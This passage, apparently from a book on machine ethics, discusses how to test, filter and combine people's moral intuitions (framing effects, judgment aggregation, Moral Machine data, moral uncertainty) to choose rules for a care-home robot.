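In all 16 driverless-car vignettes that Awad and colleagues used, the majority spared the law-abiding pedestrians, so the verdicts came close to counting one intuition 16 times. A test set compiled from philosophy books would overcount intuitions about trolley cases in the same way.

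Extra versions still help to average out slips. Survey statisticians estimate that *n* related answers are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. Answers to ten versions are worth ten independent answers if ρ is 0, about 1.8 if it is 0.5, and about 1.1 if it is 0.9.

However, grouping cases can introduce a moral view unnoticed. Peter Singer would treat the switch and the footbridge as one dilemma, while people who see a moral difference between them would count them as two. The designers can avoid taking sides by grouping cases according to how people answer them. If nearly everyone who accepts one refusal also accepts another, the two cases belong in the same group.

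### Confident, calm and disinterested judges

Rawls wanted to test principles only against judgements made without the ordinary excuses for a mistake. In *A Theory of Justice*, he sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. In his 1951 paper, he also requires that the judge look carefully into the facts, hear each side, and face no penalty for the verdict.

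The care-home panel fails one of these tests because its nurses have a personal stake. Every call means more work for a nurse, so they gain when the robot accepts a refusal. The designers could recruit nurses from another home, but a strict ban on personal stakes would also exclude the residents, who know best what it is like when staff override them. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, compares biased moral judges to jurors no court would allow, such as the defendant's relatives or, in a rape trial, a rape victim. But courts hear victims as witnesses, and the panel could likewise hear from residents before it votes.

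It is also not obvious that only calm judgements should count. *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium* (Brophy, 2009) lists strong emotion among the conditions that can discredit an intuition, but adds that it can sometimes make one more credible. A nurse who is angry because a resident shouted may judge that resident unfairly, but one who is distressed at seeing a resident held down may have noticed something that a calm colleague missed.

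We could count only the judgements that people make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. This would remove careless mistakes more effectively than sincere ones, because a person can hold a prejudice under all three conditions.

### Would people give the same answer a week later?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to judge six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognise. For the 288 people in the final sample, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

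On the footbridge dilemma, 10% of people switched from one side of the scale to the other. On two of the other dilemmas, 16% and 20% switched, by an average of about 3.4 points, which is too far to be just wavering around the midpoint.

These figures set a minimum for the error rate. If 20 out of 100 people reverse their verdict, each of those 20 gave at least one wrong answer, unless the right answer changed during the week. That makes at least 20 wrong answers out of 200, or 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because this count misses people who gave the same wrong answer twice.

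Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a reversal is no cause for concern if the person had a good reason for it. The designers should therefore ask nurses why they changed their answers, as they did with the religious refusal, and give less weight to judgements that change for no reason.

### Order and wording

A sound judgement should also survive changes that make no moral difference, but people's judgements can change with the wording alone, which psychologists call a *framing effect*. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) retells the best-known example. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of those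 who read that 200 people "will be saved", but by only 22% of those who read that 400 people "will die", which is the same outcome.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from such effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two trolley cases and two disaster cases like Tversky and Kahneman's. One trolley case always involved a switch. In the other, the agent either pushed someone in front of the trolley or dropped them through a trapdoor.

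| Comparison | Answer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch case first, or push case first | The two cases are equally good or bad | 24% or 45% |
| Switch case first, or trapdoor case first | The two cases are equally good or bad | 46% or 70% |
| "Die" or "saved", philosophers | Prefers the gamble | 79% or 32% |
| "Die" or "saved", other academics | Prefers the gamble | 83% or 43% |

The switch case was the most sensitive to order. When it came second, its average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale of badness, an effect size (*d*) of 0.62. Effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. For the push case, *d* was only 0.18.

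Philosophers were no less susceptible to these effects than other participants. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the effects were just as large. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who judged the two trolley cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when the switch came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

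In the participants' defence, they may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme more attractive. But the wording was just as ambiguous when a disaster case came second, and people's preferences then moved closer to an even split.

Order effects can also arise from careful reasoning. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that the switch case is similar and condemn it too, to be consistent. Such adjustments are part of reflective equilibrium, but here the result depends on which case came first.

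Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how many moral judgements these effects change. If 88% of people agree with a judgement when cases are presented in one order and 66% agree in the other, about 22% of people have a view that depends on the order, and 78% do not. Across the significant effects in the studies she reviewed, an average of 80% of judgements would have stayed the same, with a range of 60% to 96%. She thinks 80% is high enough for a belief to be justified until someone finds a reason against it.

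McDonald and colleagues object that the review missed many studies and that a difference between two groups is not the probability that a given person's judgement depends on the frame. Arithmetic supports the second point. A gap of 20 percentage points could mean that 20% of people would switch in one direction and nobody in the other, or that 35% would switch one way and 15% the other, in which case half of all judgements depend on the frame. The 80% is therefore the maximum share of judgements that don't depend on the frame. To measure the real share, researchers have to show both versions to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

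McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral choice. In studies that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. At that size, a randomly chosen person from one group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

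Framing effects seem to be real. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous), later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) contrasts framing effects with *priming*, the supposed power of barely noticeable cues to alter judgements.

An effect of 0.22 is too small to discredit moral judgement in general, but it could easily change which of two rules fits the judgements better when the difference is small. The designers can control for it with little effort by shuffling the order of the refusals for each nurse, and by describing the same option to some nurses as "respecting the resident's refusal" and to others as "leaving the resident untreated". They should give less weight to judgements that differ between the two descriptions.

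### Principles or verdicts on cases?

So far the test set has contained only verdicts on particular cases. Some philosophers think these are the wrong judgements to start from. Nye (2015), in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods*, argues that ethics should rest on *directly plausible* principles, which seem true when considered apart from what they imply. On this view, cases can suggest a principle or help clarify it, but a conflict with someone's verdict on a case is never in itself a reason to reject the principle.

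Nye gives the example of a slaveholder whose verdicts depend on race. Asking him for verdicts on more cases would not help, because the same prejudice would shape each one. But someone could ask him directly whether race should matter, and explain that it amounts to skin colour, hair texture and where a person's ancestors lived. The principle behind his verdicts is hard to believe when stated like that. The care-home designers did something similar when they asked the nurses why religion should count against a patient.

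The argument shows that questions about principles can expose errors that verdicts on cases conceal, but not that those verdicts carry no weight of their own. "Always save the greater number" seems true until one recalls Harman's doctor, who could save five patients by killing one healthy person. The principle then loses its appeal because the killing seems wrong, so the verdict on the case is still the reason for rejecting the principle. This holds even if, as Nye could say, the example merely clarifies what the principle means.

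Huemer also distrusts many verdicts on cases, but recommends sorting intuitions by how open they are to bias:

| Kind of intuition | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | One should turn the trolley | Emotion, culture and evolution |
| Mid-level | Adultery is wrong | The same, plus overlooked exceptions |
| Abstract | The right action is always the one with the best consequences | Overlooked exceptions |
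| Formal | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Few, in Huemer's view |

Abstract principles arouse less emotion, and human ancestors did too little abstract reasoning for evolution to have shaped opinions about them. Formal intuitions limit what a moral theory can look like without calling anything good or bad. Huemer gives them special weight and adds four rules for screening the rest:

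1. Look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and do not rely heavily on any single one.
2. Set aside intuitions that few people share, that belong to one's own culture, or that flatter one's own society.
3. Distrust intuitions in favour of behaviour that would help a person to reproduce.
4. Distrust intuitions that favour oneself.

Huemer calls the result revisionary because it could overturn much of common-sense morality, including most traditional rules about sex between consenting adults. One worked example concerns the common belief that it is wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another. Two actions are available:

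| Action | Effect on the first person | Effect on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| First action | −1 | +2 |
| Second action | +2 | −1 |
| Both actions | +1 | +1 |

If two actions are each wrong because they harm someone, a plausible formal principle implies that doing both is wrong, even though doing both leaves each person better off. Huemer suggests that we may have to give up the belief about harm, but admits that its defenders could reject the formal principle or define the forbidden harms more narrowly.

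Formal intuitions can overlook exceptions too. One on Huemer's list is that if A is wrong and B is wrong, doing both is wrong. Suppose two medicines each harm a patient when taken alone but cure the patient when taken together. Giving either one alone is wrong, but giving both is right. A more careful version of the principle, which requires that B be wrong even for someone who does A, avoids this counterexample, but it took a case to show that the first version was flawed.

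Formal principles are most useful to a machine's designers as error checks. GenEth already uses one that prevents two cases with identical descriptions from getting opposite verdicts. Another would have caught the learned driving rule that made each of two actions preferable to the other. But designers cannot use formal principles to choose between "Prevent harm" and "Check for confusion", since both are consistent.

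Huemer's second rule also has the awkward consequence that it can exclude every judgement on a question. In a slaveholding society where few people opposed slavery, it would have set aside the abolitionists' intuition because it was uncommon and the slaveholders' because it flattered their society.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, disagree with Huemer and do not rank intuitions by how general they are. General principles attract wider agreement than particular verdicts, but they are vague, and the verdicts show where a principle needs limits. For example, an engineers' code of ethics forbids discrimination by age, yet many people think that a driverless car that must hit either a child or an elderly person should spare the child.

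Experiments also cast doubt on whether principles are a separate, more reliable source of evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether killing someone as a means to save others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among those without philosophy degrees, 60% said yes after reading the push case and 50% after the trapdoor case, although the victim is a means in both. For philosophers the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. A panel that judges principles and cases in one sitting may therefore let one set of answers influence the other.

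The safest course is to include both the nurses' verdicts and the principles they find plausible in the test set, and to record the two separately. If a rule fits the verdicts but conflicts with the principles, the designers have found a disagreement worth discussing, which a single combined score would hide.

### Should a judgement be easy to formalise?

Most moral views are too vague to program. Caspar Oesterheld, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, thinks this is helpful, because the need for precision forces people to discard many intuitions that stand in the way of a coherent ethics.

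Some moral distinctions would probably be discarded, including those between killing and letting die, between direct and indirect consequences, and between intended and merely foreseen effects. Oesterheld argues that these depend on a human habit of ignoring effects that are distant in time, space or causal steps, and that a machine might not reason in causal chains. People generally agree on "do not kill" only because it is vague, and the agreement disappears once someone defines killing exactly. Oesterheld concludes that machines should follow preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy the preferences of everyone affected.

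The argument is right that vagueness can hide disagreement. But requiring ideas to be formalised favours those that are easy to write down. An idea that is hard to define may still be correct, and whether people can formalise it depends on their tools and patience. Some non-utilitarian ideas can be formalised, as MedEthEx showed by representing respect for autonomy as a number, which was crude but useful. Preference utilitarianism is also difficult to formalise because someone has to define what counts as a preference, and Oesterheld acknowledges that this problem remains.

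Designers can also compare rules by fit with less formality than the argument requires. The robot's rule must be precise, but the judgements used to test it need not be. A nurse need not define trickery to say that it would be wrong to trick a resident into taking a pill. If none of the candidate rules can express that idea, they will all fail the case, and the designers will know that something is missing. They would miss this if they removed the judgement because it was hard to formalise.

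### Collecting better judgements

Filters remove poor judgements after people have made them. Cecchini and colleagues also try to improve the conditions under which people judge. They look for automatic moral judgements that people hold with some confidence, and not for guesses or mere preferences. Their method has three stages:

1. **Collect and filter.** Researchers run controlled experiments with experts and lay people, possibly in virtual reality, and record how confident each person feels. They use techniques from psychology to reduce bias. For example, they can tell participants that a question is controversial, ask them to consider the opposite answer, or show them images that contradict a stereotype.
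2. **Justify.** Researchers connect the remaining intuitions with principles, evidence and theories, and other people criticise the arguments.
3. **Decide.** Some conflicts will remain between intuitions that are free of known bias and have good reasons behind them. Cecchini and colleagues call these *reasonable intuition conflicts* and leave them to public debate and politics.

The third stage sensibly limits what the method can settle. The examples given include the conflict between free markets and consumer protection in the use of personal data for marketing.

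The first stage depends on whether the techniques work. Cecchini and colleagues cite evidence that drawing people's attention to framing reduces its effect, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to imagine other descriptions and saw no reduction, so the designers would have to test each technique on their own panel. The emphasis on automatic judgements is also a risk, given the debunking arguments against quick reactions to unfamiliar problems.

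Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, would go further and predict judgements nobody has yet made. They describe a surgeon who is woken at three in the morning and has a few minutes to decide which patient will get a kidney. Their proposed program would learn how that surgeon normally judges, then predict what the surgeon would say if informed, clear-headed and impartial.

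They start by asking people which features of patients should and should not matter. In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency and time on the waiting list should count and that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants. The researchers then present pairs of patients whose features pull in different directions, ask who should get the kidney, and fit a model to each person's choices. Finally, they correct the model for three sources of error:

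- **Ignorance.** Give people different amounts of information and measure how their answers change.
- **Confusion.** Vary the number of features or patients, and see whether people start to rely on a feature only when there is too much to take in.
- **Bias.** Leave out the features that people say should not matter, then check whether the model still treats, say, black and white patients differently when everything else is equal. A postcode, for instance, can stand in for race.

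The corrections use standards that people already accept, since hardly anyone defends a judgement by saying that it came from ignorance or confusion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the program to advise surgeons, not replace them. If it disagrees with a surgeon, the surgeon has a reason to stop and think or to consult the hospital's ethics committee.

Nobody can fully check such a prediction, because no fully informed and impartial surgeon exists to compare it with. The designers could test part of it by briefing some people thoroughly and checking whether the model predicted their new answers. They must also decide what counts as an error to correct. If someone weighs a feature differently among nine features than among three, they may be confused, or the additional facts may have changed what matters. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these two explanations are hard to tell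 apart.

### Confidence, reliability and stakes

The designers can weight the judgements by how confident people are, by how reliable the judgements are, or by how much harm an error would do. The weighting can change which rule fits best. In this example, Rule A fits the nurses' judgements about two minor refusals, and Rule B fits their judgement about one grave refusal. Rule A fits best if all three judgements count equally, but Rule B could fit best if they are weighted by harm.

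| Weighting | Values for the minor and grave judgements | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 each | 2 | 1 |
| Confidence out of 10 | 4 each; 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Reliability | 0.9 each; 0.7 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Reliability and stakes | An error costs 1 each; 50 | 1.6 | 20 |

Confidence is the easiest to measure, because the designers can ask people how confident they are. Cecchini and colleagues cite evidence that confident moral judgements are also more stable. But Huemer warns against relying on strength of feeling alone, and Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing may affect how strong an intuition is even when the verdict stays the same. The designers can ask for confidence ratings in the first week and check whether they predict which answers stay the same in the second.

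Confidence is supposed to indicate reliability. If a judgement is right with probability *r* and errors are independent, the statistically correct weight is the logarithm of *r* / (1 − *r*). A judgement no better than a coin toss then gets no weight, and one that is 90% reliable outweighs five that are 60% reliable. Even slight reliability can be useful. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, points out that someone who knows that a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time has reason to bet on heads, though no reason to believe that the next toss will be heads. Similarly, a robot that has to act has reason to follow a slightly reliable judgement, even without reason to believe it.

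Stakes matter when choosing a rule to install, even though they don't affect whether a judgement is true. Going against a correct judgement does harm *c*, as does following a wrong one, so following a judgement is better by (2*r* − 1)*c* on average. In the table, this gives the grave judgement a weight of 0.4 × 50 = 20, even though it is the least reliable of the three.

High stakes also call for better evidence. McDonald and colleagues argue that a degree of unreliability that is acceptable when errors do little harm may be unacceptable when errors could break up families. If a judgement about a grave case is unreliable, the designers should therefore ask more people and describe the case in more ways, rather than trust the judgement or drop it. Until the answer is clear, they should have the robot call a human.

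Weighting by stakes can introduce a hidden bias, because someone has to put a number on how serious each error is. If the designers count only physical harm, wrongly overriding a clear-headed resident will get almost no weight, and the scoring will favour "Prevent harm" before any rules are tested.

### Measuring reliability without an answer key

Measuring how reliable a moral judgement is seems to require comparing it with the moral truth, but anyone who knew the moral truth would not need to choose rules by their fit to human intuitions.

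Demaree-Cotton avoids the problem by looking for inconsistency. If a person approves of an action under one description and condemns it under another, at least one of the answers is wrong. Seeing this requires no moral theory, only agreement that the change in description is morally irrelevant. It is easy to agree that the order of the questions is irrelevant, but harder to agree about some other changes. In several studies, people's answers changed when the agent was "you" instead of "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this difference is irrelevant, because people know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

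Huemer offers a second solution. Showing that a moral judgement is false requires another moral judgement, but facts about psychology or history can show that the judgement's source is untrustworthy. If the nurses' answers vary with the length of their shifts, the designers have reason to doubt those answers even if they have no view about refusals.

| Filter | What the designers must assume | What it misses |
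|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question a week later | The right answer has not changed | Mistakes that people make every time |
| Change the order or wording | Order and wording do not matter morally | Mistakes that every version produces |
| Exclude judges who stand to gain | Self-interest distorts judgement | Sincere prejudice |
| Provide more facts | Which facts are relevant | Mistakes about values |
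| Remove features that people say should not matter | People are right about those features | Prejudices that people openly defend |
| Reduce prejudice with counter-stereotypes | People deserve equal respect | Prejudices that the designers share |
| Weight cases by the cost of errors | What counts as a cost | Costs that the designers leave out |

The first three filters avoid this circularity almost completely, but the last two rest on substantial moral views. Cecchini and colleagues accept that their own method does too. They reply that complete neutrality is impossible, since even choosing what to tell participants requires judging what matters, and that it is better to rely openly on the norms of science and liberal democracy than on unstated ones. This is reasonable for a public institution in a democracy, but people who reject those norms have no reason to accept the result.

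Three checks on a moral judgement don't require assuming which judgements are right. We can check whether a person gives the same judgement over time, whether they give it however the question is worded, and whether they have a personal stake in it. These checks can find errors, but passing them doesn't show that a judgement is right. Someone who owns no slaves might defend slavery every week, in every wording, and pass all three.

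Coherence among moral judgements can provide some positive evidence that they are true. Huemer imagines six witnesses to a robbery, of whom two report the same number plate and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, yet a detective can be nearly certain of the plate that two of them agree on, because the chance that even two of the six would guess the same wrong plate is about one in 145 million. In the same way, true moral judgements might fit together while mistaken ones conflict with one another. But agreement is strong evidence only if the witnesses have not talked to one another. Nurses who trained at the same hospital and work on the same ward have been talking to one another for years, so their judgements are not independent.

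## How can the judgements of people who disagree be combined?

If the designers add residents, relatives and staff from other countries to the panel of nurses, the judgements will be more independent but will also conflict more often. The designers then have to derive one set of rules from many people's views.

### How much do people disagree?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is one of the largest studies of moral preferences. It analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, collected through the Moral Machine, the website about driverless cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail and the visitor chooses which of two groups it will kill. The researchers varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers, and whether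 the car has to swerve.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but even these preferences were far from unanimous. The probability of sparing a character was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so when the two groups differed in age, about one choice in four spared the older group.

The researchers compared 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and territories with French links. Compared with respondents elsewhere, those in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing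 humans over pets.

These are mostly differences in strength, but strength matters when two preferences conflict. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that in Eastern countries the preference for sparing law-abiding people was stronger than the preference for sparing the young. A car that followed local opinion might therefore treat a jaywalking child differently in Tokyo than in Bogotá.

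The visitors were volunteers, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. About 490,000 of them answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, but none of these characteristics reversed any preference.

Philosophers disagree too. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Trolley problem*, 63% of respondents would turn the trolley and 13% would not. According to PhilPapers' *Footbridge*, 22% favoured pushing the man off the bridge and 56% opposed it. Most of the others were undecided, found the question unclear or thought it had no correct answer.

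### Whose judgements belong in the test set?

The case for experts is that they know more and have thought longer. The public may also hold prejudices that no machine should follow. Savulescu and colleagues note that the Moral Machine did not test whether visitors would rather save members of their own ethnic group, and that many people probably would. The philosopher John Harris called the whole exercise "useless".

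But experts don't agree on a moral theory that could replace the public's judgements. Moral theories also rest partly on intuitions, so relying on philosophers means relying on the intuitions of a small and unusual group. Savulescu and colleagues add that in a democracy, public support is some reason in favour of a policy. Awad and colleagues argue that ethicists' solutions will be useless if citizens dislike them so much that they refuse to use driverless cars.

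Experts and the public can differ over whose lives an automated car should save. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving and the Moral Machine's visitors both put human lives before animals' lives, but the commission prohibited any distinction by age, while the visitors strongly favoured the young. Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, though they do not conclude that policymakers should adopt the public's preference.

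The people a decision affects have their own claim to have their judgements counted, because they will live with the result. In the care home these are mainly the residents, who may disagree with the nurses about how much risk a person should be allowed to take. Affected groups can also have conflicting interests. Cecchini and colleagues give the example of car makers, who have a financial reason to protect their customers, and governments, which may care more about pedestrians and cyclists.

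Savulescu and colleagues reject letting each person choose their own car's ethics, though this may seem simpler than combining everyone's judgements. In an earlier survey, 76% of participants said that cars should save the most lives, but participants were much less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice them than one that would protect them. If everyone bought the protective car, the roads would be more dangerous for all.

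The objection is weaker when the choice affects only the person who makes it. A clear-headed resident could tell the robot in advance what to do about refusals that endanger nobody else, so the designers would not need to combine anyone's views. They would still need a common rule for infectious residents and for residents who were already confused when they arrived.

### How can consistent people form an inconsistent panel?

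Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara, a resident's daughter, agree that the robot should call a nurse if the resident is too confused to decide *and* the harm is serious enough to justify interfering. Otherwise, it should accept the refusal. They then consider a particular resident.

| | Too confused to decide? | Harm serious enough? | Call a nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
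| Cara | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the principle that all three accept. If the designers put these majority answers in the test set, no rule system that follows the principle can match them all.

A group's majority votes on the reasons for a decision can conflict with its vote on the decision itself. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a more extreme case, in which three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so a majority accepts every condition, yet all three oppose the purchase.

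For example, the PhilPapers survey classified 1,401 philosophers as accepting or rejecting each of the two actions in the trolley cases.

| | Push the man | Do not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn the trolley** | 370 | 690 |
| **Do not turn** | 7 | 334 |

Most philosophers would turn the trolley (76%), and most would not push the man (73%). But 704 gave the same answer to both cases, and 697 gave different answers. So there are majorities for turning, for not pushing and for treating the two cases alike, and these three views cannot all be right. The last majority is tiny, and nobody voted on that question directly. Still, designers who took the majority view on each point would have a contradictory test set.

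### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

A cleverer voting procedure might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit proved that none can meet three conditions together:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of individual views, provided that each person answers every question, is consistent and accepts whatever follows from their answers.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which person holds which views.
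- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to a question depends only on individuals' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions and their conjunction ("both are true"). No procedure that meets the three conditions can guarantee a collective view that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

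The table for Ana, Ben and Cara shows why. Exactly two people accept each of three statements: "the resident is too confused", "the harm is serious enough" and "do not call". Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must therefore treat all three statements alike. Accepting them all contradicts the shared principle. So does rejecting them all, because the group would then hold that the robot should call even though the resident is not too confused and the harm is not serious enough.

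### What does each way out cost?

A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of the conditions or by accepting an incomplete view.

| Procedure | Result for Ana, Ben and Cara | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | call | Overrules the majority on what to do |
| Vote only on the conclusion | do not call | Gives no shared reasons |
| Let one person decide | that person's view | Ignores everyone else |
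| Accept only what more than two thirds accept | nothing settled | Stalemate |
| Pick the consistent view closest to everyone's | three-way tie | May need a tiebreaker |

List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that voting on the premises first also rewards insincere votes. Cara, for example, does not want the robot to call. If she pretends to think the harm is slight, the majority on that premise disappears and the robot accepts the refusal.

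Someone must also decide which questions are the premises. The panel could first vote "yes" on confusion and then "no" on calling, and infer that the harm is not serious enough. Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore influence the result.

Voting only on the conclusion avoids this, but the verdict "do not call" alone gives a robot little guidance about the next resident. The premises are more useful because they give conditions that the robot can apply to new cases. The designers should still check the conclusion, since the pay-rise example shows that voting on the premises can lead to an action that everyone opposes.

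The two-thirds threshold works because any three majorities of that size share at least one person, and that person's views are consistent. A panel that uses it will often reach no decision, so the robot would need a default, such as calling a human.

The majority's answers will be consistent if an odd number of people can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. This is because the majority's answers are then the same as the middle person's. List suggests that discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but nobody can rely on it.

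Picking the closest consistent view is similar to choosing a rule by its fit to people's intuitions. The designers could skip the majority verdicts, compare each candidate rule with every individual's answers and choose the one with the most matches. The chosen rule will be consistent if all the candidates are. With Ana, Ben and Cara, though, each person's set of answers differs from the other two sets in four places in total, so the three sets tie.

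### Pool the judgements first, or fit a system to each person?

Designers can either pool people's judgements and fit one rule system to the result, or find the system that best fits each person and then combine the systems. The two methods can produce different results.

Suppose the panel has nine members. Four judge every case as "Always accept" would, three as "Prevent harm" would, and two as the revised "Check for confusion" would.

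| Kind of refusal | Always accept (4 people) | Prevent harm (3 people) | Check for confusion (2 people) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-headed, harm only to self | accept | call | accept | accept, 6 to 3 |
| Confused, harm to self | accept | call | call | call, 5 to 4 |
| Danger to other people | accept | call | call | call, 5 to 4 |
| No harm to anyone | accept | accept | accept | accept, 9 to 0 |

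If the designers first pool people's judgements into majority verdicts, "Check for confusion" wins because it matches all four. If they first fit a system to each person's judgements and then let each person vote for their own system, "Always accept" wins with four votes, and "Check for confusion" comes last with two.

Pooling judgements first finds the compromise here because the nine people's views fall along a line, with the supporters of "Check for confusion" in the middle. But it separates verdicts from the views behind them, which is how Ana, Ben and Cara ended up with a contradiction. Fitting a system to each person first keeps their outlook intact and lets them revise their own judgements before anyone combines them. But it needs many more judgements from each person, since several systems will fit someone who has judged only a few cases. A simple vote also ignores that someone may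 find their second choice nearly as good as their first.

### Averaging moral theories

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, that of one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. A common proposal is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, which is the average value that the theories give to an action, weighted by the person's confidence in each theory. In Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the sum for an action *a* is in effect

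C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + …

where each C is the confidence in a theory, the C's add up to 1, and each W is the value of the action according to that theory.

Suppose the designers have 80% confidence in a theory that stresses autonomy and 20% in one that stresses welfare. A resident refuses an important medicine.

| | Autonomy theory | Welfare theory | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0 | −10 | −2.0 |
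| Call a nurse | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

Calling is better. But the welfare theory doesn't require the number −10. If its supporters measure harm in units ten times as large, −10 becomes −1, the average for accepting rises to −0.2, and accepting becomes better, even though the theory still ranks the actions in the same way. To use the average, someone has to decide how a unit of lost autonomy compares with a unit of lost welfare, which is much of what the two theories disagree about.

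The philosopher William MacAskill proposed *Borda voting*, which uses only rankings, for combining moral theories whose values can't be measured on a common scale. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose each of the nine panel members ranks the rule systems by how many of that member's verdicts they match. "Check for confusion" then gets 11 points and the other two get 8 each, so Borda voting selects the compromise that did not win the simple vote.

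A disadvantage of rankings is that they do not record how much better one option is than another. If people have equal confidence in two theories, the theories have equal influence, even when an option is slightly better according to one and catastrophically worse according to the other.

### Borda voting on the Moral Machine data

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried Borda voting on real answers. They used 51,122 Moral Machine visitors who had completed all 13 dilemmas in a session, and proceeded as follows:

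1. They wrote six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological (based on duties, rights or rules). One utilitarian principle was to save the most years of life, on the assumption that children are 10 years old, adults 35 and older people 60, and that everyone lives to 85. One child then counts as much as three older people.
2. They calculated how often each visitor's choices fitted each principle, and treated the result as the visitor's confidence in it.
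3. They gave each principle a share of the 100 seats in an imaginary parliament. In one version each visitor had their own parliament, and in the other a single parliament reflected the average visitor.
4. The parliament voted on each dilemma by simple majority, by Borda voting or by following the principle with the most seats.
5. They counted how many of the six principles each decision respected and how many it violated.

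With only two options, Borda voting is almost the same as majority voting. It differed here because delegates could give an option no points when their principle did not settle the case.

Borda voting looked effective on average, but Kuilman and colleagues decline to call it the winner. The results varied widely between dilemmas and depended on how the researchers coded the principles. Virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, was left out because it is hard to formalise, so no delegates represented people who think that way.

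The scoring also depends on how the researchers divide the theories into principles. If they had written five versions of utilitarianism and one deontological principle, a utilitarian decision would have fit more principles without being any better. Another weakness, at the second step, is that a choice can fit a principle by accident. Someone who always spares children will often save the most years of life without thinking about life expectancy.

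### Teaching a machine to act on several theories

Ecoffet and Lehman used reinforcement learning to train simple agents to act on two moral theories at once. The agents moved around small grids that represented trolley problems. The utilitarian theory counted all harm, and the deontological theory counted only harm that the agent caused.

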